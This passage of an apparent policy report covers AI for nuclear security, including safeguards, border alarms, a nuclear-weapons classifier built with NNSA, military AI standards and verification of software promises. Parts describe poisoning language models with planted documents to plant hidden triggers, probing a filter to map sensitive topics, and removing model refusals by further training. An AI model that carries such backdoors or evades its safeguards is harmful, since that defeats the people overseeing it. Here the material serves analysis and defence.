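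That figure would be more useful than the 98%. Almost every alarm at a border is false, whereas fuel containers move routinely and the inspector worries mainly about movements the software misses. A network trained on ordinary, declared transfers might not recognise an undeclared one that uses an unfamiliar container or vehicle. Seals and measurements of the fuel would then have to reveal the loss. AI can also help with the measurements, though *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021) reported that it only sometimes matched traditional instruments.

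Satellite images matter most where inspectors cannot go, as at many Iranian sites since the attacks of June 2025. A program can compare images of a site over time and point an analyst to a new road, building or excavation. But it has very few confirmed examples of secret nuclear plants to learn from, and most new buildings have nothing to do with weapons. Experts at an IAEA workshop in January 2025 advised the agency to develop its own tests of satellite-image software, run under the conditions in which inspectors would use it. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, which summarises the workshop, also warns of fake images, video and text. A government could use them to plant false evidence about a rival's nuclear programme.

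The workshop summary rules out letting AI recommend conclusions about whether a state is keeping its promises. A finding that a state has broken them can send its case to the UN Security Council. The accused government would demand to see the evidence, and it would hardly be enough for inspectors to say that a neural network had flagged footage as suspicious.

### Insiders and plant computers

Employees who steal a little at a time, as Leonid Smirnov did at Podolsk, are hard to catch because each theft looks like a measurement error. Software that compared weights, door records and radiation readings over many months might show that the small losses always occurred on one person's shifts. *Tracking Material Transfers at a Nuclear Facility with Physics-Informed Machine Learning* (Dayman, Hite and colleagues, 2021) describes work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory on following material through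 a plant by combining data from different sources.

Monitoring employees is harder. Suppose a site has 5,000 workers, one of whom is planning a theft, and its software wrongly flags 1% of honest staff. Security officers would have to investigate about 50 innocent people to find the thief, and the suspicion could damage careers. Good examples for training the software are scarce because few nuclear insiders have been caught, and those who were caught may not resemble those who were not.

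A plant's computers also need guarding. In 2019 hackers got into the administrative network of India's Kudankulam nuclear power plant, but the separate network that runs the reactors was unaffected. AI can learn what normal network traffic and instrument readings look like and alert staff to anything unusual. Researchers in an IAEA project practised this on Asherah, a simulation of a fictional power plant. They can stage attacks on it that no operator would permit on a real plant, and can work with foreign colleagues without revealing a real plant's secrets.

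An AI program that detects unusual activity at a nuclear plant depends on the readings it receives. At Natanz, the Stuxnet worm recorded normal readings and played them back to the operators while it damaged the centrifuges. A program using the same readings would have detected nothing unusual. Readings from separate sensors on the centrifuges, wired outside the plant's network, would have been harder to fake.

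### What rivals could give each other

Rival governments could exchange a good deal about these tools without exposing a guarded site.

| Subject | What they could share | What they would keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Simulated spectra, recordings from mock-up sites | Readings from real stores of weapons material |
| Border alarms | How often each type of cargo causes an alarm | The level at which a given detector responds |
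| Cameras | Staged footage, methods for measuring missed events | Site layouts, camera positions, guard routines |
| Insiders | Training courses, anonymous accounts of past cases | Personnel records, rules for flagging an employee |
| Satellite images | Tests based on commercial pictures | Spy-satellite images, the signs analysts look for |
| Cyber incidents | The type of attack and how staff found it | Network plans, weaknesses not yet repaired |

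The simulated city that Bachleda and colleagues used shows how rival states could cooperate in the way the first row describes. Three American national laboratories and a university built it, one of the laboratories hosts it on a public website, and research teams submit their results to a common ranking. A Chinese or Russian team with access to the data could find out whether its software beats the American programs, and neither side would have to reveal what its border posts use.

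Sharing statistics on radiation alarms would help the United States and China because they trade so much. When a shipment of tiles sets off an alarm in Los Angeles, officials at the Chinese port it left may know exactly what it contains. Pooled figures on such cargo would help both countries clear it faster. They would help less with weapons material, because customs officers rarely find it and neither country has many cases to share.

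Incident reports would help estimate how often people try to steal nuclear material. Since the 1990s the IAEA has kept a database to which more than 140 countries voluntarily report thefts, losses and seizures of nuclear and other radioactive material. It includes only incidents that states discover and choose to disclose, so the true number of attempts is unknown. A government may also delay reporting a theft until it has fixed the security weakness that the report would reveal.

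### Poisoned data, evasion and borrowed software

A government that trains a detector on a rival's data has to trust that data. Someone could create a blind spot by labelling certain dangerous examples as harmless, or by adding a hidden mark that makes the program ignore whatever carries it. The program might still score well on ordinary tests, which do not contain the mark. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to put a hidden flaw in language models of different sizes. The flaw only made the models produce nonsense after a particular phrase, and a radiation detector is a different kind of program. Still, the result suggests that mixing a rival's data with a much larger amount of one's own may not make it safe.

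Using foreign data only for testing is less risky, because a bad test set can mislead engineers about how good their detector is but does not change the detector. Each side could also generate its own examples from published physics and compare them with the other side's.

Evasion is a danger even when nobody has falsified the data. A smuggler caught at a border may go to prison, but one with a copy of the detection software can test loads in private until he finds one that passes. The 99% catch rate in the example above would then be misleading, since it describes average test cases, not an opponent who has prepared for this detector. Publishing a common test while keeping the working program and its settings secret reduces the danger, as do random searches, which a smuggler can't predict from a copy of the software.

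The risk that an adversary will learn to evade an AI detector is greater in safeguards, where the inspected state owns the building and knows where the cameras are. If the state also had the program that reviews the footage, it could test ways of diverting nuclear material until it found one the program did not flag. Inspectors would therefore have good reason to share their methods and overall error rates but not their trained models. Inspected governments might object that they cannot challenge a tool they cannot examine.

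Software can also make its user dependent on the supplier. *Operationally Focused Data Analytics for Optimizing Radiation Portal Monitor–Based Nuclear Smuggling Detection* (Kuhn, Peña and colleagues, 2023) describes how the US nuclear security agency has placed radiation monitors at ports, airports and land crossings around the world and linked them to cameras and scanners. A host country that relied on American AI to interpret the alarms would need software updates as cargoes changed, and sanctions could cut off those updates. The country might also fear that the software contained a hidden channel for spying.

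The host could take some fairly simple precautions, such as running the program on computers with no outside connection, retraining it at home and keeping an older method running alongside. Bachleda and colleagues' results are another reason to keep the older method, since the template method did better when few false alarms were allowed. These precautions would not prove that a trained network contains no hidden flaw, because engineers cannot read its behaviour from its millions of internal numbers as they can from ordinary code.

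### A filter for weapons knowledge

General AI models raise a different security problem, because a user could ask one for help building a nuclear weapon. The user would still need uranium or plutonium, which remains the hardest part to obtain, but the model might help a state or a well-organised group avoid some mistakes.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). It separates conversations that may concern weapons development from those about nuclear power, medicine or policy. NNSA specialists had spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Anthropic's Claude models in a secure setting. They then wrote a list of warning signs that they could share with Anthropic, which used it to build the classifier.

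The agency could not reveal classified information and the company did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. There were more than 300 of these, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

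These results leave the false-alarm rate uncertain. Every error was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed, so the percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning. If there were about 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80 (0.97⁸⁰). At that rate, it would wrongly flag 30,000 of every million harmless conversations on nuclear subjects.

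When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second program, which processed several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. Anthropic has not published the share of dangerous real conversations that the classifier catches, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many it missed.

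A good score might also be partly due to the model behind the filter. Claude cannot reveal a classified fact it never learned, whether or not the filter works. The filter is probably most useful for blocking help with problems that are hard but not secret, where a capable model could work out the answer.

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, so that others could build similar filters with NNSA. It is unclear how many have done so.

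A laboratory in China or Russia could adopt the method without receiving any American secret. Both countries have weapons designers who could write their own list of warning signs and test a domestic company's filter on invented prompts. The governments would need to exchange only the procedure and perhaps a set of harmless prompts, which would show whether each filter wrongly flags questions from students and journalists. They could also report the share of concerning prompts their filters caught, but no government could check another's figure without seeing those prompts.

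Sharing the finished filter would be less wise. Anyone with unlimited access could change a question word by word, see when the filter's rating switched from harmless to concerning, and so learn which subjects American weapons specialists consider sensitive. China and Russia have tested many nuclear weapons and might gain little from that, but the filter could leak to a country that has never built a nuclear weapon.

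These filters also work only when the developer runs the model. Several Chinese companies, and some American ones, publish models that anyone can download and run without the filter. For those models, developers would have to keep dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to refuse, and users can sometimes undo the refusals with further training.

### Cooperation through the IAEA

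Most of the visible cooperation on these tools takes place through the IAEA, whose members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland and Britain paid for the January 2025 workshop on AI in safeguards, and Russia and Germany supplied staff, almost three years into the war in Ukraine. The arrangement suits rivals because the agency is the host, so no government has to ask an opponent for help.

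The IAEA's *Improved Assessment of Initial Alarms from Radiation Detection Instruments* describes an earlier project on border alarms. Researchers from Madagascar and Cambodia contributed to the project, which led to TRACE, a tool that helps officers judge whether a declared cargo could explain an alarm. The agency also brought together more than 150 experts from over 75 countries in August 2023 to discuss radiation detection, including the use of AI, according to its account of the meeting.

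A newer IAEA project deals with attacks on the AI itself. The agency's *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies* gives the project's approval date as 30 April 2025. According to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*, participants are to look for weaknesses in AI at nuclear facilities, develop protections and train staff, and research organisations from every member state may apply. One danger the project addresses is poisoned data. Rivals could work on this problem together fairly safely, because a method for finding tampered data is useful to defenders whatever data they hold.

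IAEA members disagree on how far to trust AI. The agency's 2025 guidance for the nuclear power industry treats AI as an aid under human control. At the agency's first symposium on AI and nuclear energy in December 2025, an American Energy Department official suggested that AI could reduce the share of plant operation done by humans to 5%, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *L'AIEA envisage d'accroître l'efficacité des centrales avec l'IA*. With so few staff, a plant would have fewer people who might steal material, but also fewer who might notice that a reading looked wrong.

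It is unclear whether any rival states have a bilateral programme on AI for nuclear security. The United States is unlikely to have one with Russia or China, because its official nuclear security work with both has stopped. The United States and China could begin by testing alarm software on simulated data at the nuclear security centre outside Beijing.

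## Shared safety standards for AI with military uses: the case for and against

Before American and Chinese engineers could test border alarm software together, they would have to agree on a safety standard that defines a false alarm and limits how many a good program may raise. Such a standard is easy to agree on because neither country loses if the other catches more smugglers. Standards for military AI are much harder, since software that avoids accidents may also be more effective in combat. Much of the AI that armies use is also military-adjacent, meaning that companies built it for civil or general use and armies then adopted its models, methods or tests.

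### What a standard could contain

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes international standards for testing weapons that rely on AI. It calls for common benchmarks, records of failures that appear only after a system enters service, and minimum scores in unfamiliar conditions. A program that learned to recognise vehicles in forests, for example, may misidentify them in a desert. The paper proposes banning AI from nuclear launch decisions outright, but similar standards could apply to a missile-warning program.

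| Part of the standard | Example for a missile-warning program | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms | A false alarm is any report of an attack when nobody has launched one | Whether to count alarms that an operator dismisses at once |
| Test methods | Simulated launches, sunlit clouds and a broken sensor | Whether the simulation is realistic |
| Reliability thresholds | No more than one false alarm in 1,000 test runs | How many missed attacks to allow |
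| Fielding and updating | A full new test after any major change | Which changes are major |
| Incident reports | A notice of any false alarm that reached a senior commander | How much to admit |

Reliability thresholds require a lot of testing. To be 95% sure that a program fails less than once in 1,000 runs, engineers need about 3,000 runs without a failure, because a program that failed once in 1,000 runs on average would have a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Simulation makes 3,000 runs practical, but the result holds only for the simulated conditions. The standard would also need to limit both false alarms and missed attacks, because reducing false alarms usually means missing more attacks. Few governments would tell a rival how many incoming missiles their system might miss.

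Rules for updates are necessary because developers change AI models so often. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons calls for a new review after a substantial update. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the directive does not define "substantial" or say how often to retest a system that keeps learning. Britain's 2024 guidance is more specific. It proposes certification, outside audits and a ban on delegating certain decisions to machines, but it is not binding.

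All of these are common rules, which set out what a system must achieve, whereas shared techniques are ways of achieving it. Two governments could agree that a warning program must cope with the loss of one sensor while each keeps its training method secret. Common rules therefore reveal less than shared techniques do, but they do not help a government whose engineers cannot meet them.

### Declarations, summits and UN votes

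No rival governments are known to have agreed on anything this specific. The most detailed American initiative is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States issued in February 2023 and revised that November. Governments that endorse the final version, which has ten measures, say they will give each military AI system a well-defined use, test it rigorously for that use throughout its life, and train staff to guard against automation bias. They also say they will be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and will check that critical safety features still work in systems that keep learning.

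The declaration sets no test, score or deadline. It asks each state to let its own defence staff audit its methods and data, so foreign governments have nothing to inspect. Most of the countries that have endorsed it are American allies and partners.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced *Pathways to Action*. The document (REAIM, 2026) invites governments to write testing into their procurement rules, certify systems "where appropriate", and link each system to the uses for which it has passed tests. It also recommends audit trails, incident reporting and voluntary confidence-building measures such as visits and crisis communication.

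The document contains no numerical thresholds and does not mention nuclear weapons. Five months earlier, an expert commission on REAIM had recommended a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the summit did not take up the recommendation, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

Support for the summits has fallen. According to RSIS, more than 50 countries endorsed the text from The Hague in 2023 and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed its declaration there. The list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later grew to 45. It includes three nuclear-armed states, France, Britain and Pakistan, but not Pakistan's rival India.

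| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No invitation |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution 80/58, December 2025 | Against | Apparently in favour | Against |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

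Resolution 80/58 deals with military AI in general. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Klare. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions, the same day it adopted resolution 80/23 on nuclear command systems. The United Nations reported that Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against resolution 80/58, and that Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China is on neither list, so it presumably voted in favour.

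The resolution arranged only three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was to give the committee a factual summary at its next session, that autumn. The Trump administration opposed even this. Klare connects this opposition to the president's aim of winning a race for "global dominance" in the technology.

Russia has long argued that existing international law is sufficient and that the subject belongs with a group of experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva. That group works by consensus, so Russia can block its decisions. China says it wants the United Nations to lead, which fits its record. It apparently supported the UN text but has endorsed no summit text since 2023.

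The United States is more willing to deal with China directly. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expects the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models as part of their new AI dialogue. A modest standard between them may therefore be easier to reach than a global one.

### Why a rival's accident matters

If a Chinese warning program mistook a research rocket for an American missile, the United States could suffer a nuclear strike even though it had not attacked. American generals therefore have a strong reason to want this program to pass a hard test, though they may want much of China's other military software to fail.

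Nuclear plant operators on both sides of the Cold War accepted this reasoning after the 1986 Chernobyl accident spread fallout across Europe. In May 1989 they met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its members share reports of faults and send teams to review one another's plants, and they keep the reviews confidential. The operators risked less by cooperating than armies would, however, because a safer reactor gave a rival no military advantage.

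Common tests might also reduce the pressure to field systems early. An army that expects its rival to skip testing may skip its own to keep up, as players feared in the crisis exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran. If each side believed the other would complete the same tests before fielding a system, both could wait without fear of falling behind.

Common terms would make promises easier to compare. The United States and China could both report one false alarm a year from their warning software, but the figures would be hard to compare if one country counted every false alert and the other counted only those that reached a general.

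### A model of the race

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study when states cut safety to get ahead. In the model, two states compete to develop a powerful but dangerous military technology. Each chooses a level of safety, and the winner deploys the technology. A disaster would harm both equally.

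value of the race to A = *s*ₐ × *P*ₐ + (1 − *e*) × *s*ᵦ × *P*ᵦ

Here *s* is the chance that a state can deploy the technology without a disaster, *P* is its chance of winning, and *e* is enmity, on a scale from just above 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. If enmity is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Each state starts with a certain research capability, and any increase in safety reduces its performance by the same amount. The state that performs better is more likely to win, but not certain to.

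Suppose A and B are equally capable and both start with a safety level of 0.9. If only one cuts its safety level to 0.7, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%.

| Choice | Value to A if enmity is 0.5 | Value to A if enmity is 0.9 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay at 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.495 | 10% |
| Only A cuts to 0.7 | 0.625 | 0.517 | 24% |
| Both cut to 0.7 | 0.525 | 0.385 | 30% |

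Cutting safety leaves A worse off when enmity is moderate but better off when it is high. B has the same incentive under high enmity, so both may end up with a payoff of 0.385 when they could have had 0.495. A standard that held both to a safety level of 0.9 would leave each better off, but signing it would not by itself remove the incentive to break it secretly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. They also found that rivals who learn each other's capabilities tend to relax if they are far apart but cut safety sharply if they are close. Overall, races were safer when states had this knowledge than when they did not, except when small leads were nearly decisive and enmity was high.

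That exception could apply to the United States and China. Detailed test scores would show each country how close the other was, which might speed up a close race. Sharing test methods, or only whether a system passed, would carry less of this risk.

There is also some evidence from human behaviour. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind tended to choose unsafe development over safe development. This may not hold for generals, who are responsible for a country's defence and answer to superiors who may fear an accident more than a delay.

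The model fits a general race for powerful AI better than it fits nuclear warning. Several states can have good warning systems at once, so there is no single winner. Safety and performance also overlap in nuclear warning. A program that mistakes clouds for missiles performs badly, and its owner would want to fix it even without a standard. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a fixed trade-off between safety and performance is restrictive.

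### When a safer system causes more accidents

Methods that make AI more reliable often make it more capable too, so an army may use a safer program more often, and the extra use can cancel the gain in safety. Suppose an army uses a program 100 times a year and 2% of uses end in an accident, which makes two accidents a year. A new method halves the rate to 1%, but commanders now trust the program and use it 300 times a year, so accidents rise to three. When the accident rate halves, the total falls only if use less than doubles.

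Economists call this risk compensation. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an online tool for exploring such effects, risk compensation can happen without competition, but competition often makes it worse.

The result also depends on what the extra uses replace. If people had previously made those 200 additional decisions and got 3% of them disastrously wrong, they would have caused six accidents a year. The army's total would then fall from eight to three. So anyone who uses risk compensation to argue against a shared safety method needs to know how often the alternative fails.

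If a government adopted better warning software, its leaders might rely on the warning system more, though they could not use it more often because it already runs day and night. They might cut the number of analysts who check its reports, or become more willing to launch on warning. Either change could make false alarms much more dangerous, even if the software made them rarer.

### Secrets, barriers and cheating

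An enemy can also learn from tests where a system is weak. A report that a program recognises 95% of vehicles in clear weather but only 60% in dust would be useful to an army planning to attack in a sandstorm. The choice of tests can also reveal a weakness, since a government that refuses to include dust may be hiding its system's poor performance in those conditions.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues answer that governments could agree on methods without disclosing sensitive details, and then have their own staff test their systems. They want a voluntary consortium to revise the standards as the technology changes, because a fixed treaty would soon be out of date. But they also suggest that the consortium could coordinate audits and verify compliance, which it could hardly do without seeing some of what governments want to keep secret.

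A standard can favour the country that writes it. The state with the most data and the best test ranges could choose tests that its own systems already pass and make passing them a condition for sales to allies. China made a similar complaint in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which objected to exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China a year earlier, so Beijing might see a demanding American standard as another restriction, even if its only purpose was to prevent accidents.

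*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the weaker competitor gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers help with civil nuclear power to states that forgo nuclear weapons. Washington would probably refuse such a bargain on AI, because it would have to give China technical knowledge while using chip controls to try to slow China down.

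A rival may also sign a standard and ignore it, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on germ weapons. The side that complied would then deploy more slowly and have a false sense of security. The problem may be worse with AI, because inspectors have no equivalent of the physical measurements that nuclear treaties rely on (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). This objection is strongest against a rule that delays useful weapons. A state that secretly ignored a limit on false missile warnings would mainly endanger itself, although its rival would share the danger.

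### Which research rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks of working together in four areas: protocols (written procedures, such as company safety frameworks or rules for reporting incidents), verification (ways of checking claims about an AI system), evaluations (tests of what a system can do or how safe it is) and infrastructure (including shared computers and testing software). For each area, the paper considers whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

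| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

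Bucknall and colleagues concluded that rivals can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on evaluations and infrastructure, though they didn't rule out the latter two. Protocols carry less risk because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Evaluations are riskier partly because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and a rival can reuse their techniques. For instance, researchers found some years ago that telling a language model to think step by step greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Infrastructure has the highest risk ratings because a partner could tamper with shared software or use shared computers to build something harmful.

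The ranking is a limited guide to military cooperation because it covers only risks. Bucknall and colleagues left the benefits to later research, and an area may rank as safe because cooperating on it would make little difference. The ratings are also based on judgement rather than measurement, so other experts could reasonably rank an area higher or lower.

A more serious problem is that protocols get low risk ratings on the assumption that negotiators can leave out sensitive subjects, but almost everything in nuclear command is sensitive. A written procedure for testing a warning system, unlike one for testing a chatbot, might reveal which sensors the system combines and how its owner expects them to fail.

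Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that governments and companies also use standard-setting to promote their own interests. They mention Chinese-backed telecommunications standards that China then applied to foreign companies, but consider such misuse an exception.

### From a glossary to joint tests

Governments can choose how far to go, and the steps that would reassure a rival most also tend to reveal most.

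| Option | What each side would reveal | What it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | How it understands a few terms | Promises that mean the same to both |
| Published testing policy | Which offices approve systems, and by what steps | Some evidence that the rival tests at all |
| Common test on invented data, run separately | Which failures it worries about | Engineers on both sides look for the same faults |
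| Exchange of pass-or-fail results | Roughly how ready a system is | Less fear that the rival has cut corners |
| Reports of past failures | Old weaknesses, and perhaps current ones | Lessons from accidents abroad |
| Joint test of a mock system | How its engineers work | Working contacts between specialists |
| Joint test of a real system | Actual strengths and faults | Direct evidence of reliability |

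A shared vocabulary would be useful in practice. The planned AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing, for example, has no public definition of an incident. The two governments could write one without naming any military systems. Bucknall and colleagues note that a common definition would also make it easier to connect countries' own reporting systems.

A shared test on invented data looks like the best next step. Engineers from both countries could design a fictional warning network with simulated satellites and radars, and agree on a series of faults, such as sunlight on clouds, a research rocket that radar crews weren't told about, or false data from an intruder. Each military would run the test at home on its own software, without sharing the result. Neither side could verify that the other had run it, but a government worried about false alarms would have its own reason to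 do so.

Sharing pass-or-fail results would add little unless the receiver could check them. Joint tests of real warning systems are very unlikely, because each side would learn how to blind the other. A joint test of a mock system is more realistic, although the specialists would have to avoid explaining their solutions in too much detail.

### A standard for one country

The United States could also start with its own systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a common method for judging AI across American nuclear forces. It says simpler forms of AI are already used in areas such as early-warning sensors, but it doesn't name any specific system.

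Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write the method together. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would then apply it. A program that models ageing warheads would face lighter checks than one that supports warnings or decisions.

In the tests, engineers would measure how often a program invents false information under realistic conditions, using secret military data where necessary. They would also watch how operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure. The published experiments on language models and simulated crises did not test trained nuclear crews in this way. Specialists would attack the program and its operators with known methods, such as corrupting the training data. Under the federation's memo, DARPA and the AI office would have a place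 on the Nuclear Weapons Council, where defence and energy officials approve requirements for the arsenal.

Congress has already passed a more general rule in its defence law for 2025, which says that AI must not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The rule protects the steps that follow a decision, but an AI program could still mislead the president before it is made. CNAS also recommends setting technical criteria for when to keep humans involved in nuclear processes and considering AI in reviews of the American arsenal.

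A national standard would require no agreement with Beijing or Moscow and would reveal no secrets to them. It would still give them some protection, because an American false alarm endangers them too. However, it would do nothing about false alarms in China or Russia, and tests that rivals knew nothing about would not reassure them. The command that wants a new system would also help decide whether it is safe.

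The United States could publish the test procedure and keep the results secret, much as it described the locks on its nuclear weapons in 1962 without revealing the codes. China and Russia could then adopt the procedure without signing an agreement, though the United States might never learn whether they had.

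## Checking promises about software

The United States would be just as uncertain about a Chinese or Russian promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. It can count a rival's missile silos in satellite images, but those images can't show whether the launch software requires an officer's approval.

Promises about software are harder to check than promises about missile silos, which take months to build and stay in place. A program's owner keeps the code secret, can copy it to any number of machines, and can replace it an hour after inspectors leave. If a launch program sends an order only after an officer confirms it, an engineer might remove that step by changing one setting, and no change would be visible from outside the building. Comparing military software with civil software helps inspectors little, because a program that spots forest fires in satellite images may work in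 much the same way as one that spots missile launches.

Human control also depends on how people behave. Two officers who approve every recommendation within three seconds comply with a rule requiring human approval, but they exercise hardly any judgement. An inspector could not detect this behaviour even by reading all of the code.

### What else an inspector learns

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side look everywhere, but that states refuse because inspectors would also learn other things, such as where a base is poorly defended. They therefore find the usual explanation for the failure of arms control, fear of secret cheating, incomplete. On their account, an agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by attacking or arming than by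 keeping the deal.

Their mathematical model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount on future benefits, the first state can be trusted not to cheat secretly if

[*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the cheat could lose if the agreement collapsed, *G* is the gain from success, and *k* is the cost of trying. If, for illustration, *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 2 and *k* is 0.2, the rival needs at least a 33% chance of detecting the effort when *G* is 10, and at least 89% when *G* is 20. A state that could safely allow only enough access for 60% detection could therefore make a deal when *G* is 10 but not when it is 20.

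Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Full access might have proved that he had no banned weapons, but it would also have shown his enemies how to reach him.

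A nuclear command system presents the same problem. An inspector who traced every route a launch order can take would also know which routes to cut. A rival with that knowledge might hope to attack without retaliation, so few leaders, even honest ones, would accept such an inspection.

On the other hand, a state may gain less by secretly automating a launch than by secretly building missiles. In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments, an openly automated system made threats more credible. A hidden system could not do that, though it could still make retaliation faster or more certain. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a rival learns at once when a secret effort succeeds, because the newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. Launch software could run for years without outsiders knowing, so the formula may understate how much detection an agreement on software needs.

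### Telling military from civil uses

Inspections are easier to accept for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civil uses and by how widely armies and economies use them. Inspectors need closer access when military and civil versions look alike, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

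| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civil versions look different | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships between the world wars: limits that states checked by spying |
| Military and civil versions look alike | Plants that can make bomb material: intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, drones, cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons fall there, and talks on limiting them failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite for repairs can also wreck it. The United States refused to limit the shuttle but struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban was impossible to verify and that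 inspections could reveal too much.

They expect AI to end up in the dead zone too, since any sign of its purpose would be hidden in the code and both armies and companies are adopting it widely. AI in nuclear command is harder to place in the table. Software that transmits launch orders has one job and little in common with commercial products, so states might agree on rules for it more easily. Software that interprets warnings is closer to the dead zone because it shares satellites, networks and methods with conventional forces. But even launch software is harder to inspect than a uranium plant, because inspectors who studied it would learn how to stop a country's nuclear weapons from being used. Inspecting a plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

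Jane Vaynman co-wrote both articles, but they explain one important case differently. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the missiles. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles shared boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles stood in silos, and American analysts could easily tell them from space rockets.

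If better satellites explain the success, governments seeking agreements on AI may have to wait for better ways of examining software. If changes in the missiles explain it, governments could make agreement easier by designing launch systems to be distinctive, for example by running them on separate machines that need a physical key. According to Hatz, Hickey drew a similar lesson in 2024 from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study of nuclear verification Hatz also reviews, thought the problem might be manageable if governments concentrated on things they can check, such as chips, and developed the methods early.

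Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that verification becomes the main obstacle only when both rivals are seriously open to an agreement, and that often they are not.

### A box that answers yes or no

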